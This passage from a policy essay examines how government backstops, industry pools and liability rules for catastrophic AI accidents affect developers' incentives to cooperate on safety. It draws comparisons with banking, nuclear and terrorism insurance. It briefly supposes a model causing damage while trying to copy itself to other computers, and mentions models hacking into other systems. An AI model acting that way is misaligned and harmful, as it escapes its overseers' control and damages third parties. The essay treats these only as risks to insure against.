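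CSIS wants Congress to prepare this backstop in stages. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would first set up a database of AI incidents, so that insurers and legislators could estimate how often losses occur. Reporting would be voluntary and anonymous for routine incidents and near misses, modelled on aviation, and compulsory for severe ones. State insurance regulators would meanwhile work out which AI losses businesses can't insure. Congress could then cover those losses without replacing insurance that companies could already buy.

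The law would also need a precise trigger. CSIS proposes specifying in advance what kind of AI failure counts, how large the losses must be and which official certifies the event. A vague trigger could leave victims waiting years for payment. As an example, CSIS cites the drug company Merck's dispute with its insurers over about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied, and the case didn't settle until January 2024.

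Some experts doubt that the government needs to prepare a backstop. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, quoted by CSIS, predict that concerns about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialised market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. Insurers have begun to sell AI policies, but these cover at most $25–50 million per customer. That may be enough for a business whose chatbot gives bad advice, but it is less than a thousandth of the cost of the $60 billion accident.

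CSIS responds that if Abraham and Sharkey are right, nobody would need the backstop and it would cost taxpayers nothing. The government would indeed have nothing to pay out in that case, but companies might behave differently once they could rely on the backstop. As of early December, Congress doesn't appear to have adopted the plan.

### What the White House accord asks for

In September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that deals with safety, not compensation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

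Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities during training and use, and to prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor must each check that these controls work. A board committee then receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. There is no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so two companies could both comply while running very different tests.

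The signatories also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. But the accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord doesn't require Google, for example, to help Meta after an accident, pay for Meta's auditor or warn Meta about a flaw.

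The accord doesn't appear to offer companies money, protection from lawsuits or an antitrust waiver in return for signing. The companies may hope that cooperating now will persuade the government not to impose stricter rules, though the accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will become law. Signing could also increase a company's legal risk. If Meta promised to have an independent audit and then skipped it, a victim's lawyer could use the promise as evidence that Meta knew what reasonable care required.

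### What developers would have to do together

Most of these measures deal with each developer separately. The table covers only duties among developers, so it leaves out audits and government tests that each company would face alone.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Join a shared body? | Pay jointly? | Inspect one another? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's certification plan | Proposal | No | No | No |
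| California's SB 813 | Law | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Proposal | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending, under revision | No | No | No |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Proposal | No | Only damages, and only for a model they helped develop | No |
| CSIS's federal backstop | Proposal | Yes, in effect, through the industry pool | Yes, after a catastrophic loss | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement | No, but signatories agreed to meet on standards | No | No |

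Only CSIS's plan would make developers pay for an accident involving a model they didn't help make. Even that plan relies on licensed outsiders to check safety, so a company could owe billions for a rival's accident without any right to inspect the rival beforehand.

Two of the other measures could still help developers exchange safety knowledge. Ball suggests that a private certifier or the government could pass technical information between companies that fear breaking competition law by sharing it directly. A certifier that found a flaw at OpenAI could then help Google look for the same one. Under SB 813, California must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. The groups would help write the rules for auditors, so engineers from companies such as OpenAI and Google would at least have to agree on what a good safety audit looks like.

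## Would a government backstop weaken or strengthen cooperation?

In the earlier example, five developers could cut their expected losses by $300 million if they spent $100 million on a joint safety programme. Now suppose the government promises to bear a share of those losses, *g*. The developers' joint saving falls to

(1 − *g*) × $300 million,

but the programme still costs $100 million. Once *g* exceeds two thirds, the developers save less than they spend, and no way of dividing the bill can make the programme profitable for all of them.

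A much smaller promise can change who pays. A developer that bears 40 percent of the industry's losses would save $120 million without public cover, so it would fund the whole programme itself. Public cover reduces its saving to (1 − *g*) × $120 million, which is less than the programme's $100 million cost once *g* exceeds one sixth. If the government bears a quarter of the losses, for example, this developer saves $90 million and needs at least $10 million from its rivals. The other four would have paid nothing without public cover, but they can afford this contribution because each still saves about $34 million. When the government's share is between one sixth and two thirds, the programme goes ahead only if developers split the cost.

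Something similar happens if the five developers are equal:

| State's share of losses | Joint saving | Saving for each developer | Fewest developers that could profitably pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | $60 million | 2 |
| 25 percent | $225 million | $45 million | 3 |
| 50 percent | $150 million | $30 million | 4 |
| 60 percent | $120 million | $24 million | 5 |
| 70 percent | $90 million | $18 million | Even all five would lose money |

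Public cover can make cooperation more necessary while reducing what each developer gains from it. As public cover grows, the programme needs more payers, so fewer developers can free ride. When the government bears 60 percent, any developer that drops out ends the programme for everyone, including itself. But each developer then gains only $4 million by taking part, which a few months of legal fees could use up.

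How the developers split the cost also matters more. In the group with one large developer, each small developer would refuse to pay an equal $20 million share once *g* exceeds five ninths, because it would save less than $20 million. The programme could continue only if the large developer paid more.

The share *g* applies only to losses that the government can take over, such as a hospital's damages, and not to the loss of customers' trust. If lost customers account for $100 million of the $300 million and the government bears 80 percent of the rest, the developers still save $140 million between them, and the programme remains worthwhile.

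The programme is just as useful with public cover. If the government bears 70 percent of the losses, the programme saves taxpayers $210 million, so the government has good reason to help pay for it. If it also paid 70 percent of the cost, the developers would spend $30 million to save $90 million, the same return they would get without public cover. Public cover weakens the developers' incentive when the government shares the losses but not the cost of preventing them.

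### The backstop that already exists

Limited liability is already a backstop that developers don't pay for. In the hypothetical $60 billion accident, the responsible developer could pay only $21 billion, and others would bear the remaining $39 billion whether or not the government had promised anything. The developer pays its insurer to cover $4 billion of that amount but pays nothing for protection against the rest, much of which the victims would bear.

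A government promise to pay only what a bankrupt developer can't would do little to make that developer more careless, since its shareholders would lose everything anyway. But the promise could make rivals less concerned about the developer's carelessness if government money replaced money they had agreed to pay.

A rescue can do more harm because it may protect the shareholders. Suppose they expect a 50 percent chance that the government would save the company and let them keep the $20 billion they would otherwise lose. The developer's expected loss from an accident falls from $21 billion to $11 billion. A precaution that halves a 1 percent yearly chance of the accident now saves the developer an expected $55 million a year instead of $105 million. The expectation of a rescue gives the developer less reason to be careful, even if the government hasn't passed a law or spent any money.

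*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls this problem "charity hazard", and points out that besides a bailout, a government could contain the accident at public expense, support the victims, or give the developer cheap loans and new contracts. BP seems to have received little such charity after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, although it relied on the government's emergency services and money before making any repayment. An angry public may demand punishment instead of a rescue. A developer has more reason to prevent a rival's accident if it expects strict new rules afterward than if it expects generous loans.

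*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) argues that governments can't credibly refuse to help after a disaster. If so, saying nothing still leaves a vague expectation of help. A written promise could instead set a price for the backstop, exclude shareholders from protection and make the industry pay first.

Charging for a backstop encourages precautions only if the fee depends on what the developer does. A promise to pay everything above $25 billion after the $60 billion accident would cost the government an average of $350 million a year, or 1 percent of $35 billion. Suppose the government charges the developer that amount but halves the fee if the developer takes the precaution. The precaution then saves $175 million in fees, on top of the $125 million that the developer and its insurer save in losses. The total saving is $300 million, and the precaution costs $150 million. A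 flat fee of $350 million would raise more money, but the precaution would then save only $125 million, so the developer would skip it.

### Designing cover that keeps developers involved

A government could start by covering only losses above a retention, the amount developers must bear themselves. A retention encourages each developer to limit its own risks, and sharing it across the industry also encourages developers to watch their rivals. Suppose public cover begins at $20 billion and OpenAI causes a $15 billion accident. If each developer must bear its own first $20 billion, Anthropic loses nothing directly. If OpenAI instead pays the first $5 billion and the industry shares the next $15 billion, Anthropic must pay part of the remaining $10 billion, so it has a reason to find out beforehand how OpenAI tests its models.

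The retention must also cover enough of the losses the joint programme would prevent. The developers will still fund the programme if $200 million of the $300 million saving falls below the retention, but not if only $80 million does.

Risk-based fees can restore the missing incentive. When the government bears 70 percent of the losses, the programme saves the government $210 million. If it lowers the industry's fees by the same amount, the developers get the full $300 million benefit again. But a fee that depends only on a developer's own safety does not reward that developer for helping a rival. Part of the fee would have to depend on the whole industry's record, which would let a careless developer benefit from other companies' work.

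Alternatively, the government could pay first and collect from the industry later. If it covers 75 percent of the losses but recovers 80 percent of what it spends, taxpayers bear only 15 percent, ignoring interest. That is below one sixth, so even the large developer would again fund the programme alone. But developers must believe that the government will collect. America's federal flood insurance programme borrowed heavily from the Treasury after several hurricanes, and Congress cancelled $16 billion of its debt in 2017. A levy on AI companies would also fall on surviving and new companies, while the company that caused the accident might no longer exist.

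Covering only members of a joint safety body could support cooperation even if the cover is generous. Suppose each of five developers expects losses of $200 million a year, and the programme would cut this to $140 million. The government offers to bear 70 percent:

- If the cover is unconditional, each developer expects to lose $60 million a year without the programme. With it, each loses $42 million and pays $20 million towards the cost, or $62 million in total. The programme ends.
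- If the government covers only companies that pay their share, a developer that leaves while the others continue must bear its full $140 million of losses. Staying costs $62 million, so it is $78 million better off as a member.

The government might not carry out its threat, however. If a non-member's model shut down hospitals, officials would probably help the patients anyway. But they could pay the hospitals and then bill the developer, so that public money didn't benefit its shareholders.

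A valuable public guarantee would also give members a reason to keep competitors out. Trout argues that the body couldn't arbitrarily exclude an AI company if it were a mutual insurer, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act would shield it from much of federal antitrust law but not from boycott claims. If developers refused to form a mutual, he would consider making catastrophe cover compulsory and more or less forcing insurers to provide it through a joint company. He expects developers would then pay more and have a more hostile relationship with their insurer, which might persuade them to set up their own mutual.

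Membership alone is a weak condition for government cover, as the chemical industry's experience with Responsible Care suggests. Cover should depend on something an outsider can check, such as a paid contribution, a completed inspection or engineers available for an emergency.

### Bank clearing houses before and after the Federal Reserve

American banks helped one another through panics long before the country had a central bank. Banks in large cities belonged to clearing houses, where they settled payments between their customers. A bank that owed other members money normally had to pay them in cash. During a panic, it could instead pay them with loan certificates, which the clearing house issued against securities or other collateral. That left the bank more cash for worried depositors. If it failed and its collateral was worth too little, the other members shared the loss.

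*The Promise and Performance of the Federal Reserve* (Bordo and Wheelock, 2011) traces these certificates in New York to the panic of 1857. In 1873, the New York Clearing House also pooled its members' reserves.

In 1884 the clearing house examined Marine National Bank and let it fail, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Broad-Based Emergency Liquidity*. When Metropolitan National Bank also closed, the clearing house set up a five-person committee to lend to members, and every member had to accept the certificates. In the milder panic of 1890, 24 of the 66 eligible banks took part. The New Bagehot Project reports that their borrowing peaked at $15.21 million and that only one member failed. Borrowers paid 6 percent interest, plus a further charge for each month they delayed repayment.

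Sharing losses also came with supervision. *The Joint Production of Confidence* (Gorton and Mullineaux, 1987) describes how clearing houses monitored and in effect regulated their members, with tighter control during panics. Friedman hopes that shared liability would lead AI developers to do much the same.

But private help was often not enough. Bordo and Wheelock conclude that the certificates calmed the crises of 1884 and 1890, but the panics of 1873, 1893 and 1907 ended only after banks stopped exchanging deposits for cash. Members may also have been less united than the total amount of lending suggests. *Close but Not a Central Bank* found from data on individual New York banks that they probably didn't take a united approach.

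In 1907, the worst trouble was at trust companies, which competed with banks but mostly did not belong to the clearing house. The clearing house had little up-to-date information about their finances and was reluctant to lend to them, so the financier J.P. Morgan eventually organised much of the help. An AI pool could have the same difficulty with a developer that had never let the others inspect it.

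Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913. The country had no banking panics during the Fed's first 15 years of operation, but several waves of panics hit in the early 1930s, and thousands of banks failed. In *A Monetary History of the United States*, Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued that the Fed's existence had discouraged banks from acting together. The strongest banks could borrow from the Fed themselves, so they had less reason to organise help for others, and people assumed the Fed had made such help unnecessary.

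Bernanke, then a Fed governor, discussed this argument in *On Milton Friedman's Ninetieth Birthday* (2002). In a passage quoted by Econlib, he says stronger banks used to take the lead in deciding whether a bank facing a run was basically solvent, then lending to it if it was. In the 1930s, the banks no longer played that role effectively, and the Fed didn't adequately replace them.

This is the closest historical example of a public backstop crowding out mutual help, but other factors make the effect hard to isolate. Bordo and Wheelock blame the panics mainly on flaws in the law that created the Fed and on a banking system full of small, isolated banks. Other economists point to the gold standard or poor leadership. In October 1931, President Hoover persuaded bankers to revive mutual help through a lending pool, the National Credit Corporation, but it lent so cautiously that Congress created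 a public lender a few months later.

A public backstop does not always stop rivals from helping each other. In March 2023, 11 large American banks deposited $30 billion in First Republic Bank, a struggling competitor, even though the Fed and federal deposit insurance already existed. Officials had encouraged them, and the banks feared that the panic would spread. First Republic still failed about six weeks later. The 1930s example points to a different risk for AI developers, who might dismantle their own emergency arrangements because they expect a government response that then arrives late or not at all.

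### Nuclear operators lose their federal indemnity

When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, private insurers offered only $60 million of cover for a reactor accident. The government promised to pay up to $500 million more. For this indemnity, operators of commercial reactors paid an annual fee of $30 for each megawatt of heat a reactor could produce. The operator of a 3,000-megawatt reactor paid $90,000 a year. That would cover the government's costs only if each such reactor had a full $500 million claim at most about once every 5,500 years.

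Trout objects that this fee can't have encouraged any care beyond the initial choice of a reactor's size. A plant with well-trained staff paid as much as an equally powerful plant with careless staff. The private insurers did better at encouraging care. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, they inspected plants and added surcharges for some, and these ratings were consistent with NRC reports and an INPO safety index.

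In 1975, Congress began to replace the indemnity with retrospective premiums of up to $5 million per reactor. As companies opened more reactors, the total available from these premiums grew and the federal indemnity shrank. By November 1982, premiums for 80 reactors could provide $400 million and private insurers another $160 million, enough to cover the full $560 million limit on liability, and the federal indemnity for large commercial reactors ended. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says that Congress phased it out because of concern about charity hazard.

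This history shows that a government can gradually withdraw a backstop and make companies cover one another instead. But the change may not have made them cooperate on safety, since they founded INPO only after Three Mile Island.

In 1973, several nuclear operators set up Nuclear Mutual Limited to insure damage to their own plants, which the federal indemnity for public claims didn't cover. This fits the idea that companies organise mutual help where there is no public money, although high prices from ordinary insurers may have mattered more.

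The indemnity was also meant to encourage companies to build reactors, and without it there might have been far fewer operators to form a mutual. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that an explicit public promise made private insurers and operators willing to accept more responsibility. An industry pool may need a backstop to get started, in which case crowding out would only become a concern later.

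### Terrorism insurance in Britain and the United States

Britain combined a mutual with a public guarantee from the start. After the Irish Republican Army bombed London's financial district in April 1992, insurers prepared to stop covering terrorist damage to commercial buildings. In 1993, the industry and the government created Pool Re, a mutual that insures insurance companies against these losses. Its members pay the first part of a large loss, and then Pool Re pays from the premiums it has collected. If it runs out of money, the Treasury lends it the rest, and Pool Re repays the loan from later premiums.

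Another bomb exploded in Bishopsgate, London, in April 1993 and cost Pool Re about £262 million. Pool Re has nevertheless built up billions of pounds in reserves, and it appears never to have drawn on the Treasury's guarantee. Because it pays the government for that guarantee, taxpayers have so far earned money from it.

Pool Re is good evidence that public support and mutual insurance can exist together. The guarantee probably made the mutual possible, because insurers wouldn't have accepted unlimited claims on their own. Pool Re provides much weaker evidence about how a backstop affects the care people take. It varies its prices by location and has supported work on reducing damage, but building owners can't do much to stop terrorists, and there have been too few large attacks to measure the effect of their precautions. An AI developer has far more control over whether its own model causes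 an accident.

The United States chose a less demanding arrangement. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, and Chicago's O'Hare Airport soon paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. In November 2002, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover in return for federal help with their losses.

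Under the rules in force since 2020, an insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance, then 20 percent of its remaining claims. An insurer with $1 billion of those premiums and $1 billion of claims would pay $360 million, and the government would pay $640 million. Together, the government and insurers do not have to pay more than $100 billion a year. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this support, although the government can later recover some or all of its spending through surcharges on customers.

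The scheme did bring insurers back. Surveys by the insurance broker Marsh found that the share of large American companies with terrorism cover rose from about 27 percent in 2003 to nearly 60 percent a few years later. But Trout and colleagues call the programme a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says this evidence compares American insurers with those in other rich countries. It concerns how insurers manage their own risk, and doesn't show that office owners hired fewer guards.

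American insurers don't have to join a single mutual to get the government backstop. Each has its own deductible, so an insurer has little financial reason to inspect the policies its rivals sell. If Congress copied this arrangement for AI, insurance might become easier to buy without developers being required to help one another.

### What deposit insurance did to banks

Many governments have promised to repay bank depositors, so economists have had far more cases to compare than nuclear or terrorism schemes provide. The results depend on what people expected before the government made the promise.

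In *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?* (2002), Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache studied 61 countries from 1980 to 1997. They found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, particularly where regulation and legal institutions were weak. The harm was greater when the insurance was more generous and when the government, instead of the private sector, ran the scheme. However, a country might adopt deposit insurance because its banks are already in trouble, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

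Reint Gropp and Jukka Vesala found a different result among European banks in *Deposit Insurance, Moral Hazard and Market Monitoring* (2004). Explicit insurance was associated with less risk-taking, especially at smaller banks. They argue that a written promise to depositors made it more believable that the government would not rescue other investors, who then had a reason to watch the bank. This supports the case for replacing an expected rescue of AI developers with a limited promise, but only if the developers' shareholders and lenders believe in the limit.

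The effect of a guarantee also depends on timing. *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?* (2014), by Deniz Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Min Zhu, compared banks in 96 countries and found that generous insurance was linked to more risk before the 2008 financial crisis and less during it. Guarantees can encourage carelessness in good years and stop a panic in bad ones. Repaying depositors can stop a bank run, but an AI backstop would do less to contain a crisis because repaying victims doesn't stop a stolen model from spreading.

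These studies mostly measure banks' own risk-taking and stability. Charles Calomiris's work on early American deposit insurance is more relevant to mutual help. He found that schemes in Indiana, Ohio and Iowa before the Civil War worked well. In these schemes, small groups of banks guaranteed one another's debts without a fixed limit and could supervise members strictly. After 1907, eight states set up much larger schemes with limited contributions and weaker supervision, and all eight collapsed in the 1920s. A small group of AI developers looks more like the earlier schemes, though if their guarantees were unlimited, a single accident could bankrupt several of them.

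Joint liability can also coexist with public support. The Cato Institute's *Financial Deja Vu* describes how American law makes members of the Farm Credit System, a network of agricultural lenders, jointly liable for its debt. The Federal Home Loan Banks are also jointly liable for their debt, and they have tax exemptions and a law that lets the Treasury buy up to $4 billion of that debt. Joint liability became harder to enforce during the farm crisis of the 1980s, when some healthier farm lenders went to court to avoid supporting weaker ones. In 1987 Congress authorised federal help, and the Farm Credit System borrowed about $1.3 billion with a government guarantee, which it finished repaying in 2005.

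### Care and mutual help can move in opposite directions

A government backstop could make each developer less careful but lead them all to join a safety body, if membership were required for coverage. A backstop that charged each developer a fee based strictly on its own risk would encourage care but could weaken cooperation, because a developer might keep a useful discovery secret so that its fee fell below its rivals'.

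The evidence about care comes mostly from banks, and there is reasonably good evidence that generous guarantees increase risk when supervision is weak. It is less clear that a limited guarantee is worse than an expected rescue, and the European study suggests it may be better. The clearing houses suggest that a backstop can crowd out private arrangements for mutual help, while Pool Re shows that one can support them. These few histories have many other possible explanations, so we can't tell from them how large either effect would be for AI.

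Nobody appears to have tested any of this directly on AI developers, but an experiment could at least test the reasoning on ordinary people. Researchers could adapt Reuben and Riedl's game, in which one player gains enough to pay for everyone, and have an outsider bear a growing share of the group's losses. With the numbers in this example, the large player should stop paying alone once the outsider bears one sixth of the losses, and the group should stop paying together at two thirds. If players stopped much earlier, even a small backstop might seriously threaten cooperation. A more useful test would give some groups the cover only if everyone contributed.

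### The case for government as insurer of last resort

Trout thinks AI will eventually create risks too large for any private insurer. He proposes a compulsory government scheme, the AI Disaster Insurance Program, for developers that train models above a certain size. They would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would cover the damages from specified disasters. He prefers this to reinsurance because the government could influence developers without going through an insurer.

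The fee would depend on a regular survey of experts, including the developers themselves. A method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward honest answers. Each expert estimates a risk and predicts what the others will answer. Experts earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30 percent of experts put the yearly risk of a disaster at 2 percent, but the group had expected only 10 percent to do so, those who gave that answer would earn a bonus. In theory, an expert does best by answering honestly if most of the others do too.

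Developers have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout would make most participants independent experts, and could ignore a developer's own answers when setting its individual fee. OpenAI might then raise Google's fee with a high risk estimate but couldn't lower its own with a low one. He recognises that this puts developers in a prisoner's dilemma, since they could all lower their fees by agreeing to understate the risk. To deter this, he would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers.

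This could complicate a joint safety programme. Developers need to discuss dangers frankly to reduce them, but the survey works only if participants form their predictions from their own information. Trout would bar participants from surveying experts themselves just before it. Regulators would also need to distinguish meetings about safety problems, such as a new jailbreak, from meetings about how to answer the survey.

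The second part of his plan is more clearly designed for cooperation. The government would use some of the fees to match developers' contributions to safety research through quadratic financing. The project's budget is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions:

budget = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

The formula gives more public money to projects that several rivals want. If five developers each give $4 million, the square root of each contribution, in millions, is 2. These add up to 10, and 10 squared is 100, so the project gets $100 million. The developers pay $20 million of that and the government adds $80 million. If one developer gives $20 million by itself, the project gets $20 million and no public money.

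Matching also changes what each developer gains from paying. In the version of the programme that can be any size, a dollar of research saves each developer only 60 cents, so without matching nobody contributes. When all five give equally under the matching formula, an extra dollar from one of them raises the budget by about $5 and saves that developer about $3. If the government also bears a share *g* of the losses, the saving falls to 3 × (1 − *g*) dollars, which is more than the dollar contributed until *g* reaches two thirds. At that point the programme also stops being worthwhile for the group as a whole. Matching therefore solves the free-rider problem between developers but doesn't cancel the effect of very generous public cover. Fees that fell as the research reduced the risk could cancel that effect.

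Both mechanisms have weaknesses. A developer could secretly give its money to four friendly organisations and have each contribute separately, which would bring in far more public money than a single contribution would. Honest experts can all be wrong, and the survey rewards answers that are more common than the group expected, not predictions that later come true. Trout says that the available studies fit the theory but that both mechanisms need more testing.

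Governments have also found it hard to charge for risk. Homeowners and their elected representatives tend to resist higher flood insurance prices, and AI companies would probably resist higher fees too. Private insurers may judge some dangers better because their own money is at stake. A 1981 study found that nuclear insurers were charging as if a serious reactor core accident would happen about once in 400 years of operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, later accident records showed that the insurers were closer. Trout's survey is meant to avoid relying on a single agency's estimate, and he would let insurers without a conflict of interest take part.

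A fee based on computing power would not reflect how careful a developer is. The same was true of the nuclear indemnity and would be true of Friedman's formula. Trout allows for individual fees, but the survey would need questions specific enough to tell the two companies apart, and the experts would need information that developers usually keep secret.

Gabriel Weil would instead have courts impose extra damages when a smaller accident suggests that a developer is also risking an uninsurable one. For example, if a model caused $10 million of damage while trying to copy itself to other computers, a court might add a much larger sum for the disaster that could have followed. Trout replies that this would be a new use of punitive damages and might be unconstitutional, and that juries would struggle to estimate the danger. Developers might also spend more on lawyers instead of safety. But Weil's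 approach wouldn't require the government to insure anyone, and it would punish a near miss that an annual fee might not reflect.

No insurer can compensate people after a disaster that destroys society, and Trout acknowledges that governments can't either. For that kind of risk, his fee would work only as a tax on risky activity. It might make developers more careful, but calling it insurance could mislead the public into thinking that somebody would be able to pay.

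Trout's later proposals give the industry more responsibility by having a mutual or other private cover pay before the government does. This matches the order at Pool Re, where members must lose their own money before they can draw on the Treasury's. Trout and colleagues argue that a government can ask for safety measures, openness and money in return for a backstop, and note that the nuclear scheme has made a modest profit for the public.

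His original plan also includes an expiry date, or rules that make developers take on more of the risk as they become able to. Nuclear operators took 25 years to replace their federal indemnity, largely because the industry had to build enough reactors to share the cost. AI developers might have enough money to replace theirs much sooner, but they would also have a strong incentive to persuade Congress that they still needed help.
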